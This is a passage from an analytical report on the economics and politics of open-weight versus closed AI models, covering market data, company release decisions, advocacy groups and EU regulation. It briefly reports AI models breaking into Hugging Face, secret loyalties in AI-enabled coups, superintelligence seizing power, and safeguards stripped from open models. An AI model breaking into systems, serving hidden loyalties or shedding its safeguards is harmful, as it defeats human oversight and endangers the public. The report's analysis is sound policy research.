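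Tokens are a poor guide to income, though, because the cheapest models process so many of them. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers a service that passes requests from business software to many developers' models. Four Chinese developers of open-weight models increased their share of its tokens from 11 per cent in April 2026 to 29 per cent in June, but received less than 4 per cent of the spending. In July their share of spending more than doubled to 8.6 per cent. Nearly all the growth came from Moonshot AI and Z.ai, whose new models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Customers paid the higher prices because these models could do long, complicated jobs that had previously gone to closed models.

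So a very cheap open model can take a lot of traffic without taking much money, and a capable one is the bigger threat to closed developers. Even so, open models had hardly hurt Anthropic by the end of July. It collected 65 per cent of the spending on Vercel's service, and had held more than 60 per cent in every month that Vercel measured. Google accounted for most of the share that the four largest closed developers lost. If Anthropic refused to sign the July letter to protect its income, it was guarding against losses that it expected, at least on this service.

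These data also bear on the argument that chip makers gain from cheap models. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a host cut its price for a model by 1 per cent, use of the model through that host rose by slightly more than 1 per cent. Some of the increase probably came from customers of other hosts, so use across the whole market must respond less. In the economic theory section's invented example, free models halved the cost of a task, and the chip maker gained if people then ran more than one and a half times as many tasks. For that to happen, use must rise by only about 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent cut in price. Nvidia could therefore gain from cheap models even if the market responds fairly weakly, but nobody has measured that response well enough to be sure.

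### How investors reacted to Kimi K3

Chip makers' share prices initially fell after news of a strong free model, though they should have risen if free models help chip makers. On Friday 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the Nasdaq index fell 1.4 per cent, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Wall Street Closes Lower as Nasdaq Leads Market Decline on July 17* (2026). Nvidia was down 2.8 per cent that morning. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said an index of chip companies fell about 10 per cent that week.

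Kimi K3 can't account for all of this. *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (Choe, 2026) reported that chip shares had been under pressure for weeks because investors thought them too expensive. They had already lost 4.3 per cent on the Thursday, according to The Star's *Wall St ends lower as chip weakness offsets earnings* (2026). The war with Iran was also pushing up oil prices. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI stocks lead Wall Street higher* (2026) reported that AI shares had risen two days running by Tuesday, and that the memory-chip maker Micron had gained 12.2 per cent in a day after losing 13.3 per cent the week before.

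The fall is also weak evidence about openness. Investors worried that Chinese developers could match American models with fewer chips, which would reduce demand for chips even if Moonshot AI had not released its model's weights. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, also develops open models and was one of the biggest losers. Its shares fell 23 per cent in Hong Kong on the Friday, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

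OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, so they had no share price to fall. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes the analyst Tony Sycamore as saying that Kimi K3 had cut estimates of the two companies' value by $314 billion. That figure is a rough guess, but it gives an idea of how much some investors thought was at stake a week before the letter.

### The bond-yield study

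Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, used US bond yields to infer investors' expectations about AI. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price. In theory, long-term yields should rise if people come to expect either enormous wealth or human extinction, because either would give them less reason to save. He tracked yields from 15 trading days before to 15 days after each of 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed.

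Yields on long-term government bonds typically fell by about 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by about 10 around open ones. This gap grew when Björkegren adjusted for the general trend in yields and for releases whose windows overlapped.

| Change in yield, in basis points | Closed releases | Open releases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term government bonds, median | −10 | +10 | 20 |
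| 30-year government bonds, average against trend | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27–30 |
| 30-year inflation-protected bonds, average against trend | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15–18 |

An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi covered almost only closed models, and implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points. Björkegren included open models and could hardly distinguish the overall effect from zero.

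He checked other explanations and found that a model's score, how far it was behind the best model and whether an open model came from China made no consistent difference. No single release produced the result. But he warns that 47 releases is a small sample. In some of his tests, the rise around open releases was hard to tell apart from ordinary movements in yields, though the gap between open and closed releases held up better. The changes can be attributed to the releases only if the release dates were unrelated to anything else that moves bond yields, and companies don't choose those dates at random.

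Even if the effect is real, its meaning is unclear. Investors may think that open models make faster growth or catastrophe more likely, or they may expect thousands of ordinary firms to borrow money to run their own models. The effect also does little to explain why Meta publishes models and Anthropic doesn't, because bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy rather than about who gains within it. Share prices might have been more informative, but Björkegren found them too noisy to support a conclusion.

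### OpenAI: open, closed, then partly open

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, before it had anything to sell, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world. It later published the weights of its first language model, GPT-1.

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it for disinformation and other abuse. It published larger and larger versions over the following months, and released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt, but OpenAI had no product sales to protect at the time, and it changed its policy in line with the evidence.

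OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was its first commercial product. OpenAI sold access to it from 2020 and gave three reasons for not releasing the weights: the income would pay for research, the model was too big for most people to run, and offering it as a service made misuse easier to stop. By then Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, OpenAI withheld even the model's size, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Outsiders have argued for years about which motive was the real one.

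DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later, Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but that not all of his colleagues agreed. OpenAI announced an open-weight model in March and postponed it in July for more safety tests. It published the model as gpt-oss on 5 August and launched GPT-5, a much stronger closed model, two days later.

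Competition looks like the main reason OpenAI made gpt-oss. R1 had shown how much attention a free model could attract, and nothing that happened in January 2025 made open weights safer. Safety concerns affected when the model came out, and bad test results could have stopped its release. OpenAI also gave up little income, because its paying customers already had better models.

### Meta: from Llama to Muse Spark and back

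Meta's open policy began partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, saying this would help prevent misuse. Someone leaked the weights within days. Björkegren recounts that Meta fought to remove the copies, then in July published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for this policy in a July 2024 essay, when Meta's best model was close to the leading closed ones but not clearly ahead of any. He wrote that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones, and that it could afford to publish its models because its business didn't rely on selling access to them. On safety, he argued that outsiders would find and fix flaws, and that large institutions with more computing power could keep small groups of criminals in check.

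Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025, and some people accused Meta of training it on test questions, which an executive denied. Zuckerberg then spent billions of dollars on a new laboratory. In July he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. Meta released the laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without its weights. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's open-source strategy, and Meta's shares rose 6 per cent that day. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models later.

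Money is a more likely explanation for Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed than technical leadership or fear of misuse. Meta had just paid for a very expensive laboratory, and Xu and colleagues note that it offered Muse Spark to other companies through an API, so it could now sell access to its models. The decision doesn't fit well with the usual prediction that leaders close their models and laggards open theirs. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark led on some health and image benchmarks but fell short in coding and in working independently. Hackers need those two skills most, so fear of misuse doesn't easily explain the decision either, though the model's strength in health leaves biology as a possible worry.

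On 10 August 2026, two weeks after Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, Meta resumed releasing model weights with Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a home computer with one graphics card (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push*, 2026). Zuckerberg published a manifesto for open AI the same day. He asked for lower barriers to open models in the United States so that American companies could compete better with Chinese ones (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026).

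Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) limits its claim to US models. Stronger Chinese models were already available to download, so Meta gave up fewer sales by publishing its own model than it would have in April, and probably added less risk.

### Google, xAI and Mistral

Google keeps its strongest models, Gemini, closed and publishes smaller ones called Gemma. In a memo leaked in 2023, which Nagle and Yue quote, a Google employee warned that open models had been "quietly eating our lunch". Google released the first Gemma in February 2024. It acknowledged that it couldn't take the weights back, but expected the release to have a negligible effect on overall risk because people could already use more capable systems. AI Central notes that Gemma 4 has the permissive Apache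 2.0 licence, whereas earlier versions came with Google's own conditions.

At xAI, Elon Musk has mostly released the weights of models after replacing them. In March 2024, less than three weeks after suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission, he released the weights of Grok-1. xAI was then well behind OpenAI. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, when it was already selling Grok 4. That month it also launched Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model that took many customers on OpenRouter. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, but his case for publishing Grok was mainly about transparency and OpenAI's broken promises.

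Mistral began in 2023 by publishing all its models, and said that open models would offer an alternative to an AI oligopoly and help fight censorship and bias. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large as a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft. By its own account, Mistral Large was second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API, so the company was at its most competitive when it closed its best model. It later fell further behind the American leaders and went back to publishing its large models, including Large 4 in October 2026.

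### Did the market or the danger change first?

Most of these changes followed shifts in competition. OpenAI released gpt-oss after DeepSeek, Meta returned to open weights after Kimi K3, and Mistral closed a model when it came close to the lead. Evidence about danger clearly mattered in 2019, when OpenAI watched for misuse before releasing the full GPT-2 model, and it also helped delay gpt-oss.

Meta's record is the least flattering, because its policy seems to have changed more in response to a bad product and high spending than to reported misuse. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 despite allegations in late 2024 that Chinese military researchers had used Llama. Zuckerberg's language became more cautious only after Llama 4 had disappointed people and he had started paying for the new laboratory. He may well have meant what he said, since he was writing about much more powerful systems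 than Llama.

The releases of gpt-oss, Gemma and Grok 2.5 are weak evidence of which consideration came first, because stronger models were already available and publishing these put few sales at risk.

### Models that only some customers could use

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use the model to secure their own software. OpenAI also restricted access under a programme called Daybreak. Both companies were holding back closed models that they could have sold, rather than deciding whether to publish weights.

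There was new evidence of danger this time, including the jump in hacking ability that AISI recorded that month. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was better at exploiting software flaws, though it was less clear whether it was better at finding them.

Restricting access to Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic a lot of money. About two months after Mythos Preview, on 9 June, the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 13.2 per cent of all spending on Vercel's service. Anthropic might have earned similar revenue from Mythos in the spring if it had enough computing power to serve everyone.

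But a company that chooses its customers also benefits, because it can favour those it most wants to keep and because a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for the next one. The State of AI describes Glasswing as part of Anthropic's effort to win support in Washington. The organisations left out had to trust that Anthropic had chosen fairly, unless the government stepped in.

Z.ai and Anthropic have nearly opposite commercial interests in open weights, but both delayed a general release when their models became better at breaking into computers. Z.ai makes its name by publishing models, so its decision to give GLM-5.3 to security partners first makes it easier to believe that the danger mattered. Z.ai then published its weights, while Anthropic kept its own and sold access. We would expect such delays from companies that took hacking seriously, and their later decisions match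 how each company competes.

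## Campaigners, researchers and employees

Campaign groups and academics with no models or chips to sell also disagree about open release, so commercial interest can't fully explain the disagreement. But they have funders too, and many of the AI company employees in the debate own shares in their employers.

### What the safety groups want

The groups most worried about advanced AI focus more on who may build it than on who may download it. The campaign group ControlAI wants every country to prohibit superintelligence, which Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* defines as AI able to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete" humanity. Under the treaty it proposes, countries would monitor one another and punish violations with measures such as sanctions. Miotti, the group's founder, called for such a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

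ControlAI objects to more than open release. Leahy and Alfour list it among the ways American companies have helped foreign rivals, along with publishing research papers and letting anyone use models that can hack. By that standard, a closed model that anyone can pay to use is also too open.

The Future of Life Institute asked developers in March 2023 to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Both proposals apply equally to open and closed models.

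The Center for AI Safety responded to the July 2026 letter in a newsletter, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, arguing that malicious users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and that attackers generally have the advantage. It didn't ask for a ban. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote a 2025 paper on 16 technical problems in managing the risks of open models, according to his page at the research group FAR.AI.

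A few documents ask for limits on releasing model weights. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) urged the US government to keep the weights of "high-risk AI models" from becoming widely available. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argued that developers should not open-source some of the models likely to arrive soon, "at least not initially".

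By August 2026 most safety organisations had "remained quietly neutral" on open weights, according to Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander, who is sympathetic to these groups, gives a tactical reason for neutrality. Criminals using open models would probably cause small disasters before large ones, and governments would react. A superintelligence planning to seize power would try to give no warning, so he argues that campaigners should save their influence for that danger. He concedes that a small attack might not come first, because biological attacks are rare and AI is improving fast. He also doubts that open weights will last, so supporters of open release could fairly see his neutrality as delayed opposition.

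### What the supporters of openness want

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared in autumn 2023, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit, and drew 1,821 signatures. Its signatories called openness "an antidote, not a poison". They accepted that people can abuse open models, but said that people can abuse proprietary technology too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer.

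The signatories also acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. They specified no capability level, so someone who wanted the strongest models tested before release could have signed. Of the first 82 signatories, nine were from Mistral, Meta, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng's AI Fund, which all had a commercial interest in open models. Most of the others were from universities and non-profits, including EleutherAI, which publishes models, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights.

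Thirty economists and other experts signed Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, which predicts more competition and innovation "for very low cost". They acknowledged "vigorous debate" about malicious use but did not try to settle it. The previous section discussed studies of AI markets by two of the signatories, Frank Nagle and Daniel Björkegren.

| Group | What it asks for | Capability level |
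|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A worldwide ban on development | Superintelligence |
| Future of Life Institute | A prohibition until there is scientific agreement and public support | Superintelligence |
| Center for AI Policy | No wide release of weights | "High-risk" models |
| Mozilla | Openness, broad access and public scrutiny | None given |
| EleutherAI | Open models without costly restrictions | None given |

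The two sides are often talking about different AI systems. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute want to stop the development of systems that don't exist yet, while Mozilla and EleutherAI mostly defend models like those people already use. A government could prohibit superintelligence without restricting today's open models.

### The comments to NTIA

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president, asked the public what to do about powerful models with widely available weights. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) counted 326 separate comments: 241 from individuals, 30 from firms, 25 from think tanks and research institutions, 17 from non-profits, nine from trade associations and four from senders outside these groups.

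Most of the comments favoured openness. For Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, the policy writer Dean Ball gave 332 comments to two AI models, which both estimated that about 80 per cent were broadly in favour. Ball didn't check the estimates by hand, but his own impression was closer to 70 per cent. Nearly all the organisations that wanted bans or severe restrictions were safety non-profits.

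The percentages are weak evidence of public opinion. Aaronson found that NTIA did not advertise the consultation widely, that most named respondents had a direct stake, and that a third of the individuals were anonymous. The range of organisations is more informative. According to Ball, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for American Progress and the US Chamber of Commerce all supported open models, though they seldom agree and none of them sells one. Ball also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support restrictions, although the economic theory predicts that they would.

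Some supporters of openness also wanted regulation. The Open Technology Institute (2024) joined 46 other groups and academics in asking the government to protect openness, but also wanted rules requiring "meaningful transparency and accountability" for all models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, EleutherAI warned that restrictions would cost a lot and achieve little, while the software company Databricks wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level". The AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2024), an academic group, favoured openness with control over access where safety required it. In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them.

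### Concentrated control as a danger

Some supporters of decentralisation take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously but think a monopoly on powerful AI would be a catastrophe too. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, warned both that AI might destroy humanity and that whoever controlled the strongest AI might rule everyone else. He proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without putting a central authority in charge. Examples include better air filtration against disease and more secure software.

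*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, begins with countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments can neglect schools and ignore voters because they don't need taxes from productive workers. Elsewhere, governments and companies need people's labour, which gives ordinary people bargaining power. If AI does the work more cheaply, its owners have less reason to invest in anyone else, even if no AI malfunctions and nobody stages a coup.

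Drago and Laine want to build defences against AI disasters so that governments have no excuse to centralise control, to spread AI that makes people more productive, and to strengthen democratic institutions. Open weights fit the second aim, but they may not be enough. Someone who has been replaced by a model can download it and still have nothing to sell, especially if they have to rent the computers to run it.

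*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about a more sudden loss of power. A coup normally needs the obedience of soldiers and officials, and AI could replace many of them. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Publishing a model ends exclusive access to it, but the most dangerous model may be a stronger one that its developer hasn't released. The paper therefore recommends audits and access for several independent bodies, and a closed developer could also provide both.

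Kapoor and colleagues describe a less dramatic form of power, in which a closed developer alone decides what its model may say and do, while people who hold an open model can change its rules. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they can't inspect or adapt. His essay appeared on AI Frontiers, a platform run by the Center for AI Safety. He had previously run public policy at Stability AI, which publishes open models.

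Leahy and Alfour also warn that AI companies might seize power, and quote Amodei saying so, but they conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. Companies also argue against concentrating power. In July 2026 Zuckerberg wrote in the Wall Street Journal that it seemed dangerous to treat "extreme concentration of power" as the only safe path, and Meta released Muse Glimmer within weeks.

### How wide access multiplies misuse

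The usual reply is that danger also grows with the number of people who hold a model. Suppose each person with unsupervised access to a dangerous model has a one in ten million chance of using it for a mass killing in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is about 10 per cent with a million such people and 63 per cent with ten million. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why someone might trust almost everybody and still oppose publishing the model. If only five organisations held it, such an attack would be far less likely, but each would have much more power over everyone else.

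*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an online essay, estimates that openly releasing models past a high threshold of biological capability, before society has better defences, would cause expected damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. At the essay's values of $1 million to $10 million a life, that implies about 100,000 deaths a year on average. The estimate rests on judgement, since nobody has measured how often people would attempt biological attacks or succeed. The essay also allows that open release might help with larger problems later, which could outweigh the deaths.

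Alexander is less worried, because most biological attacks so far have failed. On Wikipedia's list, the median attack by anyone other than a government killed no one. But a median doesn't reflect rare disasters, which the essay is meant to estimate.

### Proposals that try to meet both fears

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would let developers publish a model "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, proposes tightening the conditions as models become more capable and giving some weights only to verified users. Hospitals and universities could then keep private copies of models too dangerous for general release. However, a single leak can defeat such an arrangement, as one did with Meta's first Llama model.

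Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* proposes including open models in government risk reviews. A common objection is that reviewing them is pointless because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and it answered, though this does not show that the answer would have worked. Reviewers could address the objection by removing the safeguards before they begin, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

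In a 2025 sequel to his essay, Buterin proposed making people legally liable for harm from AI, with an emergency brake in case that wasn't enough. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies, which could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Authorisation would cover every such chip or none, so nobody could exempt an ally. Small machines would keep running, and people would keep their private copies of models.

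Other projects try to decentralise training itself. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. Meta's Muse Spark Open is about 80 times as large. If the method worked at that scale, building a leading model would no longer require one company to own a huge data centre. Buterin's brake would also be harder to use if developers could train on many small machines outside the system.

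### "Pacing the Frontier"

Four days after the July letter, employees of frontier AI companies published a very different one, warning that developers might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

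Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the letter had 1,224 signatories at first, and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In an early tally based on LinkedIn's workforce figures, Andrew Trask found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. People already worried about AI may be more likely to join Anthropic, so the differences don't show that working there changed anyone's mind.

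OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so employees risked little by signing. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees took a greater risk earlier in 2026. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon.

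A wish to freeze the race while ahead could explain signatures from the leading companies, but not those from Meta, which was behind. The timing also suggests that the concern was real, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach rattled Altman, who later said the industry might have to pace development.

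The employees' request doesn't mention open weights, and some signatories have supported open models. Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, signed it. So did Meta's Dawn Song, a co-author of Kapoor and colleagues' sympathetic paper on open models. OpenAI backed both July letters. Support for the request is compatible with support for open models as long as open models trail the frontier. But if American companies slowed down and Moonshot AI didn't, anyone might soon be able to download the strongest model in the world. An agreement would therefore have to include China's open developers.

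Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, thought the employees were understating the danger. He called their statement "decent by the standards of 2024".

### Who pays the campaigners

Some of the money behind safety groups comes from people with a stake in closed AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also invested in that round. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that wants binding rules for frontier developers.

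Companies that gain from openness fund much of the side that favours decentralisation. EleutherAI's early backers included Hugging Face and Stability AI. Nvidia pledged $77 million in 2025 to help the research institute Ai2 build open models. Microsoft, Google and Meta are among the Linux Foundation's corporate members. Mozilla is harder to classify because most of its income comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox and keeps its own best models closed. Surman, the Mozilla Foundation's president, described Mozilla as both a non-profit and a tech company in *AI Insight Forum* (2023).

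Several groups hold positions that their funders' interests don't explain. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a worldwide prohibition, although it received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralisation. The prohibition would also stop Anthropic from building its most ambitious products, so Tallinn's investment in the company is unlikely to explain the campaign. On the other side, the EFF relies heavily on individual donors, so company money is a poor explanation for its support of openness.

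Funders usually choose groups that already agree with them, so their money may affect which campaigners can afford staff, research and advertising more than it affects what campaigners believe. Even a sincere group can owe its prominence to a donor who profits from its views.

Changes of mind are more revealing than budgets. Connor Leahy and Leo Gao helped found EleutherAI in 2020 to build open alternatives to GPT-3. Leahy now wants to prohibit superintelligence, and Gao signed the employees' letter and wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". A wish to protect EleutherAI can't explain their current views, though both men now have other interests, since Leahy later founded an AI company with Alfour and Gao works at OpenAI. Neither change proves that their earlier support for open models was wrong.

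### The critics of both camps

Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the two July letters would both lead to a two-tier system in which everybody depends on AI but very few people own the most powerful models or the machines behind them. Open weights would embed AI throughout the economy, while a managed frontier would make a few companies indispensable in defining the dangers and writing the rules.

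This criticism is persuasive about ownership. Five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, and neither letter proposes changing that. The companies' letter requests public money for computing, much of which would go to the same firms. "Pacing the Frontier" leaves open who would decide when to slow down. If governments relied on the companies for information about their unreleased models, the companies would have great influence over that decision.

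Scott's argument is weaker if it means that openness makes no difference to corporate power. Open models cost far less than closed ones of similar ability, and Hugging Face could investigate the July break-in without any closed developer's permission. Customers who can switch suppliers also have some power over their current one, even when both rent from the same cloud firm.

Some supporters of openness share much of the critics' concern. Access Now, a digital rights group, told NTIA to consider how AI was consolidating corporate power, and the Mozilla Foundation's petition *Add Your Name* asks for policies that oppose monopolies and support AI as a public good. Other campaigners have targeted data centres. On 18 July 2026, the conservative group Humans First coordinated 142 protests against them in 42 states. It wants each community to decide whether to accept a data centre, which would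 give residents a say over the hardware used to run both open and closed models.

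## Two legislative fights compared: the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

People who lobby over a bill have to say which clauses they would accept, whereas a petition can stay vague. Two bills led to especially hard fights over powerful AI models. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 with a partial exemption for open-source models. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

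### The first European drafts

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI according to use, with stricter rules for uses such as law enforcement, so it suited models that people can use for almost anything poorly. After ChatGPT appeared, many researchers and campaigners wanted rules for the models themselves. In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a draft that covered all of these "foundation models", however weak.

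The Parliament's draft required developers to reduce foreseeable risks with help from independent experts, document their models and register them in an EU database. It also covered models under open-source licences, so a small company that gave its model away would have had much the same duties as OpenAI.

More than 150 executives signed a letter that month warning that the draft would make Europe fall behind the United States. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped organise it. TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* describes him as an adviser to Mistral and one of its owners. Mistral was then about two months old, and it published the weights of its first model that September.

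The Commission then suggested a two-tier compromise, with light duties for most models and strict ones only for the most capable. Talks broke down on 9 November 2023, when officials from several member states objected to any rules for foundation models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Parliament's side reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

### France, Germany and Italy step in

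Later that month Italy, France and Germany, the three largest EU economies, circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation", under which each developer would publish a model card describing what the model can do, its limits and how it has been tested. Developers who broke the code of conduct would face no penalties at first. The three governments also rejected the two-tier compromise.

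Ministers justified this as a matter of European sovereignty. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, said, "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much." He also worried that very large companies could comply with rules that would overwhelm a smaller one such as Aleph Alpha, a German developer. This objection to regulation is the economists' argument about raising rivals' costs. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told TIME that regulating applications instead of models was the only way for Europe "to prevent US regulatory capture".

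Mensch's argument works better against the Parliament's draft than against the compromise. Strict duties for only the most capable models would have burdened OpenAI and left Mistral almost untouched, so a company that wanted to hold back its American rivals should have welcomed them. Yet Mensch was pleased when governments turned against any regulation of foundation models. Perhaps he really believed that only applications need rules. Mistral may also have expected to build such a capable model itself.

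Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against business influence in Brussels, gives a less flattering account. In February 2024, two months after negotiators agreed on the Act, Mistral announced that Microsoft would invest €15 million in it. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had been planning the deal during the negotiations. People involved in the talks had noticed Microsoft and Google lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was doing it for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft.

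The timing doesn't prove that they coordinated. As Yandle pointed out about bootleggers and Baptists, allies with the same goal don't need to talk. The evidence that the start-ups had unusual access is stronger. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Stanislas Polu, who runs a French start-up, went to a dinner with President Macron and people from Mistral. He wrote afterwards that he had been able to "say something one week" and see the state make an announcement based on it the next.

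O's views appeared to have changed. As a minister in 2022, he said that "we need more regulation" of AI, even if Europe ended up with different rules from America. By October 2023 he was warning that the Act could "kill" Mistral. In between, his financial interests had changed and AI had become more capable. The two statements could still be consistent if the regulation he wanted in 2022 was for AI applications.

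The three governments' case had little to do with openness. Their paper never mentions open-source models. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were both European, but Aleph Alpha mostly sold access to its models instead of publishing them.

### What the open-source exemption covers

In December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators agreed on two tiers after all, but with lighter duties than the Parliament had wanted. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable for us". The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of part of the law, lists four duties for every developer that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU:

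- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and summarise their training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about what data it was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright.

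The exemption doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. The law's *Recital 104* explains that transparency and an open licence aren't enough to exempt a model that could do widespread harm.

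A common rule of thumb for estimating the amount of computation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. So the strongest open-weight model available when the Act entered into force already used too much training compute to qualify for the exemption.

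Mistral may have crossed the threshold too. Its Large 4 model has about a trillion parameters, but large models often use only some of their parameters for each token. If Large 4 uses a tenth of them, training on about 17 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold. That is slightly more than Meta used in 2024.

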